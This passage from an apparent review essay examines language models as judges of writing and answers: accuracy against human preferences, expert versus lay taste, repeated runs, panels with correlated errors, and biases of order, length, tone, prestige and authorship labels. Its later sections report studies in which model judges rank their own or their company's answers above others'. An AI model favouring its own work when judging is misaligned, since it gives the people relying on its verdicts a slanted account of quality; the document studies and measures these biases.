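Length alone is unlikely to explain this. *Beyond Correctness* describes the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. Some very long texts widened that gap, and the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. The preferred Chinese texts were also longer on average, so favoring longer texts should have helped a judge pick the preferred ones.

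Newer models have done only a little better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several on a sample of 263 of the pairs, showing each pair in both orders.

| | No rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 58.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% |
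| Qwen3-32B | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning before it answers | 63.9% | 63.7% |

The margin of error is about six percentage points, so the order of the models means little. Most did better than guessing, but none came near the specially trained model's 81.8%. GPT-5.2 is much more capable than Qwen3-32B at most tasks but did no better here. Stronger models released since then might do better, but these results don't suggest that general ability is enough.

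The results on WritingPreferenceBench fit the account in which models judge mainly by surface features. The contest results are evidence against it, because surface features explained very little there. The two results are compatible if models can recognise an interesting argument in an essay but are poor at telling fresh prose from stale prose, especially when another model wrote both texts. The contest also had advantages unrelated to taste, since it averaged 20 scores per entry and compared that average with the mean of dozens of votes, while the benchmark compared one model's choice with the view of three annotators.

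### What writers and ordinary readers want

The best evidence that experts and ordinary readers have different tastes comes from a preregistered experiment in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups read the same pairs of excerpts, each up to 450 words and in the style of a well-known author. One of the writers had written one excerpt in each pair and a model the other, but the readers didn't know which was which.

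When the models had only a prompt, the writers strongly preferred the human excerpts and the general readers leaned towards the AI ones. The reported odds ratios for writing quality, 0.13 and 1.82, imply that the writers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained a model on each author's complete books. Both groups then preferred the AI excerpts, the writers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%.

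The writers also agreed with one another more than the general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08 on the quality of the excerpts from prompted models. If we treat kappa as the reliability of one reader, the average of three writers has a reliability of 0.68, and it would take about 24 general readers to match that. A model judge could therefore agree fairly well with a large crowd's average while agreeing with almost no individual reader. The low kappa among general readers is another reason to doubt a reliability of 0.5 for the blog's readers, though whole essays should be easier to rank than short imitations of the same author.

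The 28 writers who judged the excerpts also wrote the human ones. Nobody judged their own work, but they may have favoured a style that their programmes teach. Editors, critics or novelists without that training might have chosen differently.

*The Reader is the Metric*, from June 2025, offers weaker evidence that lay readers and experts differ in taste. The researchers combined five earlier collections, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a program to predict which of two stories that person preferred, using 17 measurable features such as sentence length and changes in emotional tone. They then grouped the readers by which features mattered most in these predictions, without using any information about who was an expert. This produced a mostly lay group and a mostly expert group.

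Each collection had its own readers and stories. Critics compared GPT-4's film synopses with those of the novelist Patricio Pron, while business students compared a small model's synopses with those of average writers. Readers of the same collection could therefore have ended up in the same group because they had read the same stories. The difference in stories may also explain why the business students chose the AI text 58% of the time and the critics only 13%. The literature students all read from one collection but were split between the two groups, so the stories can't fully explain the grouping.

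### Whose taste model judges share

*Death of the Novel(ty)*, from September 2025, comes closest to comparing a model's judgement with both kinds of taste. In it, 26 professional writers marked phrases in short passages of fiction as original or as out of place in their context, and the researchers then asked models to find the same phrases. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 scored about 41 for original phrases, compared with 10 for random choice, and only about 14 for out-of-place phrases, compared with 2 for random choice.

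The researchers next had GPT-5 count both kinds of phrase in new pairs of texts, and these counts are the scores that predicted people's preferences. Originality was linked to the choices of both experts and an online crowd, though the link was weaker for the crowd and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Ill-fitting phrases were linked only to the crowd's choices.

These results don't establish that GPT-5 finds the same faults as ordinary readers and misses the ones experts see. The estimate for experts is so imprecise that its difference from the crowd's could easily be chance, and so could the difference for originality. The two groups also judged different texts. The crowd compared the output of two models, while the experts compared human writing with AI writing, so GPT-5's count of original phrases may have predicted the experts' choices partly by revealing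 which text a person had written.

Some evidence suggests that models agree more with readers who have no professional training. In Bavaresco and colleagues' study, models agreed better with non-experts than with experts on graded judgements about language. In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o's scores for very short science fiction stories with the average scores of nine students. The correlations were 0.61 to 0.69 on five criteria. One small model had written all the stories, and the stories' average scores varied little, so the students must have agreed closely for the correlations to be that high. In an anecdote consistent with this pattern, The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* (2026) calls the first AI-written entries its author read "not especially good", though ChatGPT rated them very highly.

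Other evidence suggests that larger models lean towards expert taste. Jee and Shaw found that the larger of each company's two models agreed more with film critics. In the blog contest, Opus favoured formal experiments more than Haiku or the readers did, and its verdicts matched the readers' slightly less well than Haiku's did. philosophybear compares this to a clash between highbrow and middlebrow taste. That fits the pattern, but no professional writers ranked the same essays, so Opus's preference could also be peculiar to that model.

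WritingPreferenceBench's annotators had passed a test in criticising texts and had eight hours of training, so they were more expert than the blog's readers but were not professional writers. The models' poor results there could mean either that they have ordinary readers' taste or that they have a taste neither group shares. The second is a real possibility, since o3 scored well below 50%.

The pairs that Chakrabarty and colleagues collected would allow a more direct test, because ordinary readers and professional writers have already judged them and often disagreed. A model could judge the same pairs to show which group it agreed with more. But a model that simply favored AI prose would look like an ordinary reader, so the test would also need pairs in which people wrote both excerpts. The researchers have three human excerpts for each of the 50 authors, and would only need both groups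 to compare them.

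## How much repeated runs and panels of models add

Someone who doubts a model's verdict can run the same model again or ask other models. Both are inexpensive and can produce high agreement. How much the extra verdicts add depends on whether their errors differ from those in the first.

### Asking one model many times

Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models compare each of the 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 86% of a model's runs on a pair gave that model's most common verdict. The two models' most common verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 pairs, or 76%.

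The 86% is how often a single run agrees with the majority of 50 runs of the same model. Two single runs of that model would agree less often, perhaps 80% of the time by a rough calculation. The 76% is how often the majorities of two different models agree. Taking 50 votes from each model has already removed most of the randomness, so more runs would do little to reduce the remaining disagreement, which comes from differences between the models.

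Most of the inconsistency came from 15 of the 29 pairs, where 23.6% of runs departed from the usual verdict, compared with 2.9% on the other 14. Averaged over all the pairs, a majority of three runs matched the 50-run verdict 90% of the time, and a majority of 11 matched it 95%. On the 15 unstable pairs, it took 15 runs to reach 90%. Most real comparisons are less evenly matched and should need fewer runs.

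Repeating runs also makes scores more consistent. When the models scored the answers separately, about 45% of the variation in scores was random differences between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points out of ten. Averaging 16 runs would cut that standard deviation to 0.15 points.

A user can instead turn down the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. At the lowest setting, the share of runs that departed from the usual verdict fell from about 14% to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. This makes verdicts more repeatable but hides how close they were, because a model that would choose the first essay in 55% of runs at a higher temperature may choose it every time at the lowest.

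Neither method removes an error that the model makes on every run. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the answer labelled A in 21 of the 29 pairs, even after 50 runs. Yagubyan attributes this to the answer's position, but GPT-4o-mini had written all the A answers, so it may have favoured its own answers.

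Newer models are more consistent, but a consistent model can still be badly biased. Using the lowest temperature, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models released up to April 2026. For the 16 models they ran repeatedly, self-agreement on chat answers averaged 0.94, where 1 means identical verdicts. The most consistent, Qwen 3 8B, reached 0.992 but chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though every answer appeared equally often in both positions. Running it again in the same order would repeat the error, while swapping the order and averaging would cancel much of it. Some stronger models hardly need this correction. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose each position within half a percentage point of 50% of the time.

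A model can also consistently mark passages that people don't. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a model marked and categorised passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities. The passages it marked on different runs overlapped at 0.78 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, well above the agreement between people. For the Hausa stories, its overlap with the human annotations was only about 0.20, even with credit for partial matches. Disagreement among the people explains some of this low overlap, but the model's consistency was still a poor guide to its accuracy.

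Averaging repeated runs helps most when a model's verdicts vary from run to run, and adds little when they barely change. Thelwall, for example, nearly doubled ChatGPT-4's correlation with his own ratings by averaging 15 runs.

### How many independent judges a panel contains

If different models make different mistakes, a panel could remove errors that repeated runs of one model leave. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven companies. The models classified pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

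The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, which would be expected on fewer than one item if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns.

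Some items are hard, and people miss the most common answer on those too. Kohli estimates that ten human labellers would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones across three collections of sentences, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. A fair standard for a panel of models is therefore well below one independent judge per model. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69%.

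This task has right answers, or at least a clear majority among a hundred people. Essay scoring has neither, so the figure of 2.2 may not apply to panels that judge essays. The correlation could be higher for essays if the models have similar preferences, or lower if they weigh an essay's qualities differently.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used a task closer to judging quality, with pairs of chatbot answers in which one was known to be better. Five small models, each given two prompts, served as ten judges. The judges' errors correlated at 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

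Ignoring this correlation can lead to false confidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs and tested whether the judges significantly favoured the better answers. The result was significant in 79% of the sets when they treated every vote as a separate observation, but in 52% when they counted each pair only once.

### Why a panel worth 2.6 votes can beat every member

The most successful panel in these studies was Amazon's, described in *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026). It used seven models with three prompts each, making 21 judges, to check whether a product description supported a claim such as "the colour is silver". The judges' errors correlated at 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Its majority verdict was still right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

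| Panel and task | Judges | Effective number | Average member's accuracy | Best member's accuracy | Majority vote's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, sentence pairs | 9 | 2.2 | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Small models, chat answers | 5 | 2.8 | 66% | – | 70.5% |
| Three leading models, chat answers | 3 | 1.4 | 92% | 93% | 93.3% |
| Six leading and five small models, chat answers | 11 | 3.8 | 78% | – | 91.5% |
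| Seven models with three prompts each, product labels | 21 | 2.6 | 88.0% | 92.1% | 95.2% |

These results are consistent because the effective number measures how much a panel improves on one typical member, not how good that member is. Suppose a strong judge has an error variance of 1 and a weak one has a variance of 4. A panel of strong judges with an effective number of 1.4 then has an error variance of 1/1.4, or 0.71. A panel of weak judges with an effective number of 3.5 has a variance of 4/3.5, or 1.14, so it is less accurate even though its members' errors are more independent. In the table, the panel of three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, had the smallest effective number among the chat panels but the most accurate vote.

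If a panel's members are about equally good, even 2.6 votes cut the error variance by more than half, which may be enough for the panel to beat every member. A panel is less likely to beat its best member when that member is much better than the rest, because each weak judge's vote counts as much as the best judge's. On another of Kohli's collections, the best model was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%.

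Amazon's result also slightly overstates the panel's accuracy. The researchers accepted 89% of the reference labels without human review because the panel's majority matched the label from the program that had generated the descriptions, so the panel was correct on those items by definition. A person checked 400 of them and found 12 wrong labels. Under Scarinci and colleagues' weighting, this implies errors on about 2.1% of the whole collection, which would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The best single judge would match the panel only if it had been right on roughly three quarters of the items where the majority was wrong. That seems unlikely, so the panel probably did beat every member, but by less than three points.

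### When models share a standard that people do not

All of these studies count errors against an answer treated as correct. Mukherjee and colleagues' Microsoft Research project on answers in Indian languages studied what happens without one. It used 42 judges, 27 of them versions adapted with training or examples. The comparison with people covers only the five models that rated the 1,182 answers that also had three separate human ratings.

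The researchers first calculated three average correlations for each criterion: between two people, between two models, and between a model and a person.

| Criterion | Two people | Two models | A model and a person | Model–person figure as a share of the human one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the task's requirements | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Free of made-up content | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |
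| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |

In every row, the correlation between a model and a person is the lowest of the three. If models and people applied the same standard with about the same amount of random error, the three correlations would be about equal. After correcting for the noise on both sides, the correlation between what the models have in common and what the people have in common is only about 0.58 for linguistic acceptability, compared with 0.67 for made-up content and 0.83 for the task's requirements.

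Mukherjee and colleagues call the first criterion in the table objective and the other two subjective. "Subjective" fits linguistic acceptability better than made-up content, which a rater could often look up. The gap between how much the models agreed with one another and how much they agreed with people also varied by language, from large in Bengali to very small in Telugu.

The researchers then compared each model and a person against the same target. They set aside one person's ratings, averaged the other two people's, and measured how well the first person and each model matched that average. On the task's requirements, the person scored about 0.55 and a typical model came close, at about 0.49.

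A matched comparison can also favor the model. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 36 people rated how well different kinds of advertisement would fit at various points in a chatbot's answer. The researchers compared each person with the average of the others, and GPT-5 agreed with the group more closely than 29 of the 36 people did. The test is fair, though fitting an advertisement to a text is far from literary judgement.

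Mukherjee and colleagues then averaged the models. The earlier formula for averaging two judges, who correlate with the target at c and with each other at q, extends to k judges:

c × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)q))

As the panel grows, this approaches c/√q and never exceeds it. The table below shows the researchers' results for one model, five models and one person, converted into correlations with the same two-person average. The other two columns are estimates from the formula.

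| Criterion | One model | Five models | Unlimited models (estimate) | One person | Two people (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the task's requirements | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Free of made-up content | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

On the task's requirements, five models together matched about two people. On the other criteria, they did not quite match one person, and adding more similar models would never bring them up to two.

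The researchers go further and conclude that no panel of these models could reach even one person's level on the two subjective criteria. They assumed that the gain from each extra model would keep shrinking by a constant factor of about 0.6. The formula for correlated judges implies that the gains shrink more slowly, which would put a very large panel slightly above one person on made-up content and about level on linguistic acceptability. On either assumption, a second human rater would help more than any number of extra models.

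### What further training repaired

Mukherjee and colleagues also tried to bring models' scores closer to people's by training three open models on human ratings, using a separate collection of answers to health questions. Before training, the models' scores had about a third of the spread of the human scores. After training, they had slightly more spread than the human scores.

Training improved the models' ranking of the answers much less than it widened the spread of their scores. The correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.08 to about 0.13, so the trained models mostly made the same distinctions as before but with larger gaps between scores. On one criterion, accuracy, their scores were more than twice as spread out as the human ratings.

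The best result came from Sarvam-M, one of the trained models, when its prompt also included examples that people had rated. Its correlation reached 0.18, which is still very low, though higher than the 0.12 of the much larger GPT-5.5. The health collection doesn't record who gave each rating, so nobody can tell how much of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the raters. Sarvam-M was also the only model tested with both training and rated examples.

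### The case for panels

A panel can still make sense when nobody knows which model is best. Identifying the best judge requires trusted human verdicts, which many users don't have. Amazon's single judges ranged from 76% to 92% accurate, so someone who picked one at random could have done much worse than the panel. In Kohli's main test, the panel barely beat the best model but was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the average one.

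A panel of smaller models may also judge as well as one large model at lower cost. The best-known evidence is *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) by Verga and colleagues. Kohli describes it as showing that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, cite it as finding that such a panel can agree with human raters more closely than one large judge does. This is compatible with Kohli's results, because a panel can outperform a particular large model without outperforming the best judge available.

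The advantage of a panel depends on how its members differ. Scarinci and colleagues found that three different models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Errors correlated at 0.53 between prompts for the same model and at 0.34 between different models.

Choosing models from several companies does not guarantee variety, however. The three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the closest at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models correlated at 0.42 across companies and 0.40 within Google's range. One possible reason is that strong models no longer make the easy mistakes, so their remaining errors are on items that are hard for all of them. Adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the correlation, but the researchers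 measured difficulty by how often small models failed, which may not show what is hard for a strong model.

Mixing strong and weak models made the panel more varied, because the two groups' errors correlated at only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On the main collection of chat answers, the mixed panel was still slightly less accurate than the three leading models from different companies (91.5% against 93.3%). On a second collection, where the leading models did much worse, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%). Both differences could be due to chance, since one collection had 400 pairs and the other had 300.

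Averaging several models' judgements of writing is useful when the models differ in taste. Haiku and Opus erred in different directions on unusual blog reviews, so averaging their scores helped. OpRaise's three models marked psychology essays so similarly that averaging them was no better than using the best one alone. A user can estimate the likely benefit by having people rate a small sample and checking how much the models' errors on it overlap.

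### When agreement between models is evidence of quality

Agreement among models is good evidence that a verdict is right when the criterion is checkable and the models have proved accurate on similar work. All 21 of Amazon's judges agreed on 36% of the products, and a person who checked 100 of those verdicts found no errors. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models are mediocre. Kohli's nine models were wrong 9% of the time when they were unanimous, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when unanimous. Unanimity was still informative, because the panel was wrong 37% of the time when at least one model dissented.

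For taste, agreement between models shows only that they share a standard. To find out whether people share it too, researchers need several ratings of each work from the people whose taste the panel is meant to match. They can then compare the correlations between models, between people, and between models and people, as Mukherjee and colleagues did. If a model agrees with a person about as well as two people agree, the panel's consensus probably reflects what those people value. If it agrees much less, a larger panel will mainly give a more precise estimate of the models' shared standard.

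Disagreement between models is an equally uncertain guide to which works need a human reader. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compared a panel of people with a panel of models that had rated the same summaries. The two panels' quality ratings had a rank correlation of 0.37, which rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the three human experts and the seven larger models. But the panels barely agreed on which summaries were unusually hard to judge, with a correlation of about 0.09 in both comparisons.

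A school that sends an essay to an examiner only when its models disagree could therefore miss many of the essays that examiners would disagree on. It should also send a random sample of the essays the models agree on, because an error that all the models share doesn't produce a disagreement.

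## Experiments that change the text, its label or the instructions

An experiment can show whether extra words raise an essay's mark, which a correlation between length and marks can't. A researcher adds sentences with no new information to an essay and has the judge mark both versions. The argument is the same in each, so the added words must have caused any consistent difference between the marks. Researchers can use the same method to test the effect of changing the order of two essays, the name on a manuscript or the wording of a prompt.

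Judges also change some verdicts by chance, so the experiment needs a baseline. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran every original comparison twice and counted only the changes beyond the number that repetition alone produced. If a judge changes 12 of 100 verdicts when two answers swap places and 5 when the same comparison is repeated, order accounts for 7.

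The results also depend on which answer the researcher alters. A judge that dislikes padding will look more accurate if the worse of two answers is padded, and its dislike will cause errors only if the better one is padded. Lukassen and colleagues therefore tried padding and several other changes on both. Their judges included five language models from 2026 and two from 2024. The prompt told all of them to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names.

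### Order of presentation

The best-known weakness of early model judges, sensitivity to the order of the answers, had almost disappeared in the five 2026 models tested. Swapping the two answers changed at most 6 in 100 of their verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older models.

Some recent models still show position bias on other tasks, and a model that treats both positions equally on one task may not do so on another. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of summaries in both orders. It chose the second summary both times on 794 pairs and the first both times on one pair. But when Norman and colleagues tested the same model on chat answers, it chose each position between about 46% and 54% of the time.

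Order can affect whether a model acts on a serious flaw. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a machine learning study's original design and a copy with a planted flaw. The models often chose the original in one order but not in the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. It could evidently find the flaw, but whether it did, or gave the flaw enough weight, depended on which design came first.

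People seem to have a much weaker preference for one position. No More Marking had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare stories by ten-year-olds, and reversing the order changed 23% of its 398 verdicts. If all the changed verdicts favoured whichever story came second, the model would have chosen that position 61.5% of the time. By comparison, human judges chose the script on the left in 51% of the 37 million decisions in the company's records. Those records don't show how often a human judge would change a verdict if the scripts swapped places.

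Asking the judge to compare two texts in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes any advantage that one position has, but requires twice as many judgments. If the judge acts on a flaw in only one order, the two verdicts cancel out and leave a tie, so the averaged result doesn't reflect the flaw.

### Length and polish

The link between length and high scores remains strong in some 2026 models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from American doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after the researchers accounted for which model had written it. But longer answers may also be more complete, and completeness was one of the criteria.

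Lukassen and colleagues tested the effect of length without added content, using answers that GPT-4 Turbo had padded with redundant sentences. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding, but all five 2026 models penalised it and often rejected better answers because of it. Together, the two studies suggest that current models reward detail but penalise repetition.

That may not hold for every judge. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long clinical answers still got high scores when researchers paired them with unrelated questions. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 models, but a judge that rewards detail and penalises padding could also produce that result.

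Whether a preference for length is a fault depends on whose taste the model is meant to match. Cao and colleagues found that the wordier answer tended to win in one collection of reference verdicts and to lose in another. Older research cited by Lukassen and colleagues found that models preferred longer answers more strongly than people did. None of the newer experiments measured how people respond to the same padding.

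Swapping the order of the texts or repeating the question doesn't remove a length effect, because each text stays the same length. Researchers can instead compare works of similar length or rewrite them in one style, as King and Worthington did to check that Claude's reviews were still judged better than human ones.

Tone has a larger effect than padding. Lukassen and colleagues used answers rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with their conclusions unchanged. These rewrites swayed the 2026 models at least as much as the 2024 ones. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. When the better answer had an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%.

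This may overstate the bias. In these pairs both answers were correct, and one was better mainly because it was clearer and more coherent. Rewriting that answer in an angry tone could make it less clear and remove much of its real advantage. Human verdicts on the same rewrites would settle the question, but the study has none. A panel of models would not help much, because some rewrites changed almost every model's verdict and others changed almost none.

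### The author's name and university

The effect of prestige is easy to test on a model, because a model can review the same paper thousands of times with no memory of having seen it. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o-mini ten *PNAS* papers under 40 invented names and attributed each paper to Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities in the same states.

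Papers from the less prestigious universities got lower quality scores in the physical, biological and social sciences alike. The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller and mostly disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The exception was that GPT-4o-mini recommended rejecting women's papers more often when they came from the less prestigious universities than from Harvard or Stanford, and this gap was larger than the one for men. All ten papers were good enough for *PNAS*, so the study can't show how much prestige would help a borderline paper.

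Human reviewers have a similar bias. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, in which hiding authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top institutions. According to *Need or Reputation?* (2026), other studies of human reviewers have found a preference for famous authors and top universities, though the size of the preference varies by field and method. It isn't clear whether prestige influences people or models more, because that comparison would need both to review the same papers under the same names.

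Removing the names may not solve the problem, because a model may recognise the paper. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers, probably because its training data included earlier versions or press coverage. The researchers had to change the titles and abstracts to stop it recognising the papers. This is less likely to happen with a manuscript that has never been online.

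GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. The closest evidence on 2026 models comes from Lukassen and colleagues, who attributed the worse answer to a famous AI model and the better one to an obscure model. None of the five 2026 judges was biased by the researchers' standard, which required a clear effect on at least 5 verdicts in 100. But judges that ignore an AI model's reputation may still rate a text higher when it is attributed to someone at Harvard.

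### Labels that say who wrote the text

People judge a text less favourably when it is labelled as AI-written, and the effect is larger in models. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, a book in which Raymond Queneau tells the same trivial story in many styles. GPT-4 wrote a rival version of each passage. The researchers asked 556 people and 13 models which version better matched the intended style, with no labels, true labels or swapped labels.

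| | Chose the AI version, no labels | Chose the AI version, true labels | Chose the AI version, swapped labels | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The models had no preference between the versions until they saw the labels. The plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" produced much the same result with the models, so Queneau's fame doesn't explain the effect. In a second experiment, 14 models judged texts written by all 14 of them, and the label still shifted their choices by 25.8 points.

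The researchers suggest that models learned this prejudice from people, through the training text and the feedback. But the models' prejudice is about two and a half times as strong as that of the people in the study, so a model's verdict here is not simply an average of human opinion.

Other labels can raise a model's scores. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200, then score the selections from 1 to 7. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher when told it was their own than when told another language model had made it. The true source made no difference. All ten judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, so label effects persist in models released in 2026.

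The effect was smaller for research proposals, at about 0.2 points out of ten for overall quality, and the "own" label slightly lowered scores for feasibility. Leaving out the label removes its direct effect but doesn't stop a judge from preferring text that resembles its own.

### Preference for a model's own answers

If a model ranks its own answer first, it may be biased or it may have written the best answer. Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the answer the same and changing the judge. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave the same answer. They did not tell the judges who had written each answer.

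| Judge | Average rank of its answers (all eight judges) | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own | Places by which it ranked its own answer above the other judges' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 73.7% | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 59.8% | 0.65 |
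| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 56.8% | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | 0.32 |

Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The share of rivals that a model ranked below itself is misleading on its own. For example, Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above those of nearly every rival, but the other judges also ranked them best.

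The other judges already placed Opus's answers at about 2.0 on average, so its own ranking could improve on that by only about one place, and its 0.97 in the last column is nearly the maximum. The small figure for Qwen 3.8 27B might not reflect favouritism, because a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will place a poor answer nearer the middle, whoever wrote it. That can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers the other judges already placed near the middle.

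Removing the rubric left the judges' average bias towards their own answers at 1.26 places. Naming each answer's writer reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions. The models therefore didn't need to see a name to favour their own answers. They may have rewarded answers that shared their style or their ideas about what a good answer contains.

A panel of eight models dilutes self-preference, since each model has only one of the eight votes on its own answer. But the remaining effect can still decide a close ranking. With all votes counted, GPT-5.6 Sol finished just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5. Without each model's vote on its own answer, Sonnet's average rank is about 4.5 and Sol's is about 4.7, which puts Sonnet ahead.

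A fair panel should exclude every model from the company whose work it is judging, not only the model that wrote the answer. Judges ranked the two answers from their own company 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did. Together with the average of 1.22 for a model's own answer, this implies that, compared with judges from other companies, a model raised its own answer by about 1.4 places and the answer from its company's other model by about 1.2. Excluding those models may still leave some bias, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured models that behaved like them.

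Other experiments find little or no self-preference. When the models in Chae and colleagues' study judged the story selections without labels, GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points above the others, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points below. The average self-preference was close to zero after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that mostly used two neighbouring scores. Individual judges still differed considerably, so the average may hide favouritism in some of them.

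Ansari and colleagues' judges read full answers, but Chae and colleagues' judges saw only lists of ready-made ingredients, with none of the models' own prose. This contrast suggests that self-preference depends mostly on how a model writes or explains things, though differences between the studies' tasks and statistical methods could also contribute.

Researchers can also test for bias with questions that have known answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a similar model's wrong answer to the same question. If the two rates are equal, the judge is making mistakes on difficult questions but not favouring itself. According to Chae and colleagues, this work attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to such mistakes. The method can't be used for stories, which have no wrong answers.

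For those, the best standard is the opinion of human readers. The doctors in Ansari and colleagues' study had not finished reviewing the clinical answers, so the bias in the table is relative to other models. A model that disagrees with the other seven about its own answer could still be closer to what doctors think.

### Stories that people rated alike

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) compared a model judge directly with people. It used 100 stories by Reddit users and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, without knowing who had written them. The table shows five of these qualities.

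| | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Llama: human stories | Llama: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

People rated the AI stories significantly higher on only two of the eleven qualities, elaboration and authenticity. Llama rated them significantly higher on all eleven and gave every AI story full marks for creativity. Llama had written none of the stories, so it was favouring AI writing in general rather than its own.

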